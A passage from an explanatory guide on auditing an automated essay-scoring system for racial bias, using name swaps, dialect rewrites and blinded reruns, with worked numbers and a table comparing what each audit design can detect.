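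**A blinded rerun.** Finally, the auditor removes the names from the real essays and has the system score them again. In the example, the gap within quality levels shrinks only from 0.25 to 0.22, because many real students have names that do not clearly suggest a race. The essays still contain the dialect. Translating them into standard English would remove it, but the system would then no longer be judging what the students wrote.

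### Why the parts need not add up

The name effect of 0.05 and the dialect effect of 0.20 happen to add up to the gap of 0.25 within quality levels. Because the three figures come from different essays, this sum doesn't show that names cause a fifth of the gap and dialect the rest.

The dialect test rewrites every essay in African American Language, but only some real students write in it. Suppose 40% of the Black students' essays and 5% of the white students' essays use the dialect as heavily as the rewrites do. Dialect would then account for 0.20 × (40% − 5%), or 0.07 points, of the real gap. Names account for 0.03 points, according to the blinded rerun. The remaining 0.15 points, more than half of the gap, come from something the auditor has not tested. For example, Black and white students may have written about different topics or typed their essays on different devices.

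The effects can also depend on each other. To find out, the auditor has to test every combination of name and dialect:

| Average score | White name | Black name |
|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 3.60 | 3.55 |
| African American Language | 3.40 | 3.40 |

A Black name costs 0.05 points on an essay in standard English and nothing on an essay in African American Language, perhaps because the system already associates the dialect with Black students. Changing both costs 0.20 points, not 0.25. If the score in the bottom right corner were 3.25, the two penalties would reinforce each other and changing both would cost 0.35. In general,

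combined effect = name effect + dialect effect + interaction,

where the name effect and the dialect effect are each measured from the essay with a white name in standard English. The interaction is −0.05 with the scores in the table and +0.10 with the alternative.

If the raters were biased, the real gap would also differ from the measured one, but the results of the swaps would not change. Suppose the raters scored the Black students' essays 0.10 points lower than they deserved. The system's scores for those essays would then be 0.35 points too low, rather than 0.25, relative to its scores for white students' essays of the same quality. The swaps do not use labels, so their results would still be 0.05 and 0.20. A second panel of raters that includes speakers of African American Language could help detect this bias.

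The 0.15 points that neither marker explains also limit what the district can do about the gap. Hiding names is easy and would remove the name penalty. Kucia and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-scored essays to estimate a system's average scoring error, then correcting all its scores by that amount. Applying the same correction to everyone would leave the gap between the groups unchanged. A separate correction of 0.25 points for Black students would close the average gap, but it would require knowing students' race, give extra points to students whom the system had not underrated, and give too few to those it had underrated most.

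### Which harms each design can detect

In the table, "ambiguous" means that the design can find a gap but cannot distinguish the harm from other explanations.

| Harm | Name swaps | Dialect rewrites | Errors by group on real inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower scores because of a name | Detected | Missed | Ambiguous |
| Lower scores because of a dialect | Missed | Detected, if the rewrites are sound | Ambiguous |
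| Lower scores for another feature that is more common in one group, such as a college | Missed | Missed | Ambiguous |
| Larger errors on one group's inputs, both too high and too low | Missed | Missed, unless each version has a label | Detected, if labels are equally reliable for both groups |
| Scores that have little to do with quality in any group | Missed | Missed | Detected as low accuracy, perhaps without a gap |
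| Lower scores based on an accurate estimate of a group's average | Ambiguous: a fixed penalty looks the same | Ambiguous: a fixed penalty looks the same | Missed overall, but visible among people of equal quality |
| The same answer for everyone when the correct answers differ by group | Missed, unless each version has a label | Missed, unless each version has a label | Detected |
| Raters mark down a dialect and the system copies them | Missed | Detected | Missed |
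| Some people never reach the system | Missed | Missed | Missed |
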